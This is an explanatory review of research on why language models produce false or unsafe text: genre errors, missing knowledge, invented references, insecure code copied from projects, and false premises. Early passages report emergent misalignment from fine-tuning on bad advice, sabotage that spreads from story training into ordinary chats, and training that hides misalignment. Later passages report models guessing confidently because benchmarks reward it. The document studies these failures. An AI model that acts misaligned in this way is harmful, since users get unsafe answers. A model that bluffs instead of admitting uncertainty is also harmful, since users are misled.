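*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on answers that were appropriate in their original context can still lead it to give unsafe or discriminatory answers. Checking training examples one at a time may therefore not be enough to prevent this.

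Filtering also leaves a model ignorant of the topics removed. In the discussion below the December 2025 post, one of the researchers said the team did not expect to recommend filtering, because a model that knows little about AI risks would be worse at advising people on them. Another participant argued that a model that doesn't know what cheating in training means might learn worse lessons from cheating it happened to be rewarded for.

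Adding good examples worked much better than filtering in Tice and colleagues' tests, and doing both lowered the final rate only from 9% to 7%. Adding the examples in a short stage after midtraining also gave a rate of 9%, so developers don't have to start training again. The models given good examples scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven ability tests. The largest drop was 11 points, on two of the tests, though some of that could be ordinary variation between training runs.

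A more serious limitation is that the good examples did not protect against emergent misalignment. All four models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice. O'Brien, a member of the team, reports modestly positive early results from a follow-up that tries to explain away misbehaviour that occurs during training. Good examples could also hide misalignment instead of removing it, as the helpful chats did in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

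The forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises a more speculative worry, which nobody has tested, that a capable model might come to mistrust its makers if it realised they had trained it on invented stories about good AIs. A reply points out that the model would have to recognise the stories during training or recall them in detail later.

The affinity effect suggests that the choice of character matters as well as how the character behaves. A story about a principled but sarcastic robot may improve the Assistant's behavior less than one about a patient human doctor.

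None of these experiments labelled stories about AI, so the evidence on labelling is indirect. Web addresses helped models to organise what they learned, but disclaimers did not stop them from believing false documents. In *Story Imprinting*, every training example began with a request for a story, which clearly marked the genre, but the sabotage still spread to ordinary chats. Inoculation prompting has a related weakness, since Dubiński and colleagues found that it can leave the bad behaviour tied to cues from training.

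A direct test would repeat the experiment with late bad examples, which left a model at 43% after post-training, but put a fiction marker in front of every document. If the model then chose misaligned answers only when the marker was present, labelling would confine the problem but not remove it, because users often ask assistants for fiction.

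## What this means for the reliability of generated text

Developers can change what a model learns, but users have to judge text from a finished model. Knowing why a sentence is false helps, because a remedy for one kind of error may not fix another.

### Telling errors apart

Generated text can be false for several reasons. In a genre error, the model writes what a document of the inferred genre would contain, although it would give the right answer in another setting. When knowledge is missing, the model did not learn a reliable association in training, so it writes something plausible instead. In a reasoning slip, the model has the facts it needs but combines them wrongly. In deliberate role-play, the user asked for a character who would say something false. Genre errors and role-play may involve the same process inside the model and differ only in what the user wanted.

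A simple test is to start a new chat and ask about the claim several times as a plain question, without the surrounding document.

| Kind of error | Example | Likely result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Genre error | A brochure for a real spa promises that the water cures arthritis | The right answer nearly every time |
| Missing knowledge | A wrong birthday for an obscure engineer | Different wrong answers, or "I don't know" |
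| Reasoning slip | A miscount of the letters in a word | Errors that mostly disappear when the model works step by step |
| Role-play | A medieval doctor in a play prescribes leeches for a fever | The right answer, once the model is out of character |

Some researchers call the second pattern confabulation. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes it as a model answering without enough knowledge, so that its repeated answers are arbitrary or contradict one another.

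Reasoning errors can also vary between runs. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

The test has two weaknesses. If the model learned a misconception from its training data, it can give the same wrong answer every time, and only an outside source will expose the error. A plain question also resembles a quiz, a kind of text in which people usually guess rather than leave a blank, so the model may guess too.

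### Questions about things that don't exist

*Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) showed how strongly a quiz format can influence language models. Thirteen models wrote multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 college subjects. Each question presented its concept as real and had four answers, one marked as correct. For example, one question asked which celestial event heralds the return of a sage in the "Zorban faith". Other models then answered the questions.

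No answer is really correct, so we would expect the models to agree with the marked answer about 25% of the time, but they agreed 54% of the time. Agreement rose to 86% when the question's author had first written a textbook paragraph about the concept, even though the answering model never saw the paragraph. Refusals almost disappeared for these questions. Claude 3 Opus, the most cautious model, answered 87% of them, compared with 44% of the questions written without a paragraph.

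The researchers then added a fifth option, that the question could not be answered because the concept did not exist. Models chose this option much less often than they recognised the textbook paragraphs as fictional when asked directly. This looks like a genre error, since the models can often spot an invented concept but still answer exam questions about it. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the direct test used whole paragraphs, which may contain more signs of invention than a single question.

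Base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B agreed with the marked answers about as often as the instruction-tuned versions, so the habit doesn't depend on post-training. Older models with up to 20 billion parameters scored at or just above chance. Zhou and colleagues suspect that something in newer pretraining data is responsible.

A small check from November 2025 suggests that more recent assistants still do something similar with unfamiliar terms. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek all gave wrong expansions when asked what "PGGB" stands for. Claude described a closed-end investment fund. Three answers to one question are too few to show how common this is, and PGGB is harder to recognise as a problem than a voting system that works through quantum entanglement.

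### Invented references

Scholarly prose contains references, so a model that continues it will write references even when it cannot recall a suitable paper. In an early study from 2023, Walters and Wilder checked 636 references generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's and 18% of GPT-4's were made up.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reports a much larger recent count. Ten models produced 69,557 references, which a program looked up in three scholarly databases. The share it could not confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures overstate how often the models invented references, because a reference with a slightly garbled title counted as unconfirmed. With looser matching, the range was 9.3% to 23.8%. Only 6% of the unconfirmed references, or about 2.5% of all references, resembled no known publication. Most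 of the other unconfirmed references were real papers with some details wrong. The models were mostly small or older ones working without search, so current flagship models may do considerably better.

When the prompts asked about the same topics without requesting references, none of the 3,030 replies contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that prompts induce the problem. That is true in a limited sense, since a model can't invent a reference without writing one. But the result doesn't show that asking for references makes the model less accurate about papers it knows.

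Other comparisons in the same study point to missing knowledge as a cause of errors. The program failed to confirm 26.6% of references in language processing and AI, but 50.1% in structural engineering, which has far less text online. All ten models also did worse when asked for "recent" work than for "seminal" work. The genre was the same throughout, but the error rate varied with how much the models had probably read about the papers. The models therefore seem to produce references because the genre calls for them, but whether a reference is right depends in large part on what the models know.

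The plain-question test should therefore expose many invented references, because a model with no stable fact to recall is likely to give different answers when asked again. References that a model gave in only one of three runs were confirmed 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave at least twice.

### Code that repeats earlier faults

Code provides a clearer example of context leading models to make errors they could have avoided. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that a single potential bug in the preceding code more than halved a 2-billion-parameter model's test pass rate.

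Later results were harder to interpret. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the code leading up to a line that had once contained a bug. On average, 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical one, rising to 83% for GPT-4o. But the bugs came from public projects, so the models may have memorised them. *SoK* (2025), a review of security in AI coding tools, reports an experiment that controlled for this better, in which six models received either a vulnerable function or its repaired version before writing new code. The vulnerable example made no significant difference, even when the prompt included an instruction to imitate it.

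Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested newer models as agents that explore a whole project before writing. The task stayed the same while the researchers changed only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project:

- **New web applications (96 tasks):** insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4 points, compared with having no neighbours.
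- **Real C and C++ projects (20 pairs of tasks):** the share of secure results was 35.4 points lower on average when similar code was insecure than when it was secure.

The second figure may reflect help from a secure example as well as harm from an insecure one, and the two effects can't be separated because these tasks had no version without an example. The researchers also chose places with known memory-safety flaws, where a missing check matters most. The smaller figure is a better guide to the harm from insecure code alone, at least for web applications, and is not far from the null result in *SoK*.

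When the researchers asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so missing knowledge can't explain most of these errors. When asked why they had written the code that way, the agents pointed to similar code in the project in 76.5% of cases, though such explanations may not reflect the actual cause.

The context could have this effect in two ways. The model might infer that the programmer is careless and write carelessly, much as it might infer that a narrator is unreliable. Or it might copy the nearest example of the task. Sun and colleagues also tried neighbouring code whose flaws could not occur in the new task, and the security of the generated code changed only slightly. This favours copying, because a careless programmer should be careless about other things too.

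### Answers that accept a false premise

A question can assume something false, as when a user asks how to fight a vampire "in real life". The model then has to infer whether the user wants a correction or an answer that accepts the premise.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) found in *Belief in the Machine* that models can make mistakes in both directions. They gave 15 models prompts in which a user states a belief, for example that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, and then asks whether the user believes it. The correct answer is yes, even if the belief is false. The models answered correctly 92.1% of the time for true beliefs but only 54.4% for false ones. They did better (80.7%) when the false belief belonged to someone called James or Mary. The models seem to have mistaken a question about the user's belief for a request for a fact check, which is also a misreading of the prompt's genre.

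Models verified true statements more accurately when the user expressed confidence by beginning with "I know" (92.1%) than when the statement had no such introduction (85.7%). The words "I know" contain no evidence about the statement, so a model that relies on them will also be easier to mislead.

Citations can have a similar effect. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) attached real or made-up citations to claims and measured how often seven models gave answers with false content. On average, each kind of citation raised this rate. Even for true claims, a real citation raised it in six of the seven models, by 2.8 points (DeepSeek V3.2) to 15.6 points (GPT 5.4 mini). In some conditions, though, a made-up citation lowered the rate, by 6.5 points for Claude and 13.9 for Llama, although part of this may be a statistical artefact of high starting rates.

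False premises can also affect how models judge other claims. For example, when Dies and colleagues put invented statements in prompts, the additions led models to withdraw true statements.

### The statistical explanation

Kalai and colleagues, who give the best-known general account of false output, argue that models would produce some falsehoods even if every training document were true. They do not mention genre. They call plausible falsehoods "hallucinations", the usual term in the field.

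Their argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take a set of statements that is half true ones from the training distribution and half random plausible errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. If $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share it sorts wrongly, then the share of its own output that is false satisfies

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

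Here $|V|/|E|$ is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the model's probability and the data's for the set of statements to which the model assigns high probability. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small.

Suppose a model can identify the correct birthdays of half the people in its documents and has no information about the other half. It correctly classifies every statement about the first half as true or false but does no better than chance on the second, so it misclassifies 25% overall. The formula then implies that about half its birthday statements will be false. The model could avoid this by writing "I don't know" more often than its documents do, but it would then predict those documents less accurately.

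For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a base model's minimum error rate is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once to estimate how many remain unseen.

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who use these scores to choose between models will tend to favor models that guess.

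The statistical account predicts errors where the model lacks a fact, even if every training document is true. The genre explanation depends on some documents containing falsehoods, and it predicts errors even where the model has the fact. Removing every novel and joke from the training data might reduce this second kind of error, but it would not teach the model anyone's birthday. Adding the missing facts would correct the birthday but could leave the errors in the spa brochure.

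Both accounts start from the fact that pretraining rewards matching the documents rather than telling the truth. They also describe post-trained models in similar ways. Kalai and colleagues say models are "always in exam mode", which is close to saying that a model treats every question as belonging to one genre. They trace this habit to how developers score models, but the results for base models in *Shared Imagination* suggest that some of it comes from pretraining.

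The statistical account does not easily explain invented references. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) note that publications tend to appear more than once in training data, so the minimum error rate, which is based on facts that appear only once, gives no reason to expect errors about them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Obscure papers may also be repeated less often than the account assumes. The references that Naser could confirm had a median of several hundred to over a thousand citations, depending on the model, while a typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100.

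### What the remedies achieve

A reputable web address at the start of a prompt can improve a base model's answers, especially if the model was trained on documents with their addresses attached. The citation experiment gives little reason to expect the same from an assistant. But it tested citations attached to particular claims, so an instruction to write like a careful encyclopedia might work differently.

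Retrieval works best when a database can settle the question. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that systems that match references against scholarly databases consistently reduce both invented references and errors in bibliographic details. Retrieval helps less when the search finds nothing, because the incentive to guess remains, and it won't correct a miscalculation. It can also introduce errors. The coding agents found the insecure examples by searching the project, an ability that normally makes such agents useful.

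**Asking for uncertainty.** Kalai and colleagues tested four models on 4,326 short factual questions, with and without telling them how wrong answers would be scored. When a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost one, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18, Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, and Gemini 3 Pro's by only 0.03. With larger stated penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models still guessed so often that they scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

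**Checking separately from drafting.** In the same study, each model answered every question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The table gives approximate results, calculated from the published scores, for the case where the questions did not state the scoring rule.

| Model | Right, without check (%) | Wrong, without check (%) | Right, with check (%) | Wrong, with check (%) |
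|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

This remedy reduced wrong answers by a third to two thirds, the largest measured improvement of the four. It also removed some right answers, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it.

Checking whether several answers to the same prompt agree catches errors that vary between answers, so it suits errors caused by missing knowledge. It can miss genre errors, because a model may repeat the same one, such as copying the same insecure function each time. Comparing different models does not always solve this. In Naser's study, 95.6% of the references that at least three models gave were real, but the models in *Shared Imagination* also agreed on answers about concepts that don't exist. Two models rarely invent the same title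 because a title can be worded in so many ways, but they can easily agree on a question with four options.

For genre errors, a better check is to take each claim out of the draft and ask about it in a new chat. This may not catch every error. In the code reviews, about 30% of the vulnerable programs would still have been vulnerable even if the agents had repaired every flaw they recognised. Warnings in the original prompt reduced the copying but did not stop it, so neither warnings nor reviews can replace security tests.

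### The cost to fiction

A novelist who asks for a ghost story wants the model to follow the genre, including its falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues say that post-training should stop confident falsehoods, but they explicitly exempt fiction. Some of the remedies would damage fiction if developers applied them everywhere. For example, a check for agreement between independent continuations would reject nearly all stories, because two continuations of a story almost never agree on what happens next.

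Keeping only what several models agree on would be worse because it would select the most predictable plot. Models' stories may already be too alike. Zhou and colleagues repeated their experiment with questions about imaginary stories, such as what message a character found hidden in a locket. Models that had never seen the story chose the answer marked correct 54–58% of the time.

Theory suggests a broader trade-off. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. These proofs concern formal languages, and neither they nor the remedy experiments above measure how much duller a more truthful assistant's stories would be.

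Applying the checks only to claims about the real world would avoid much of the downside, but it requires identifying those claims. In a historical novel, the user may want the date of a battle to be right and the general's last words to be invented. A model can't always infer this from the genre, so it may need clarification from the user.
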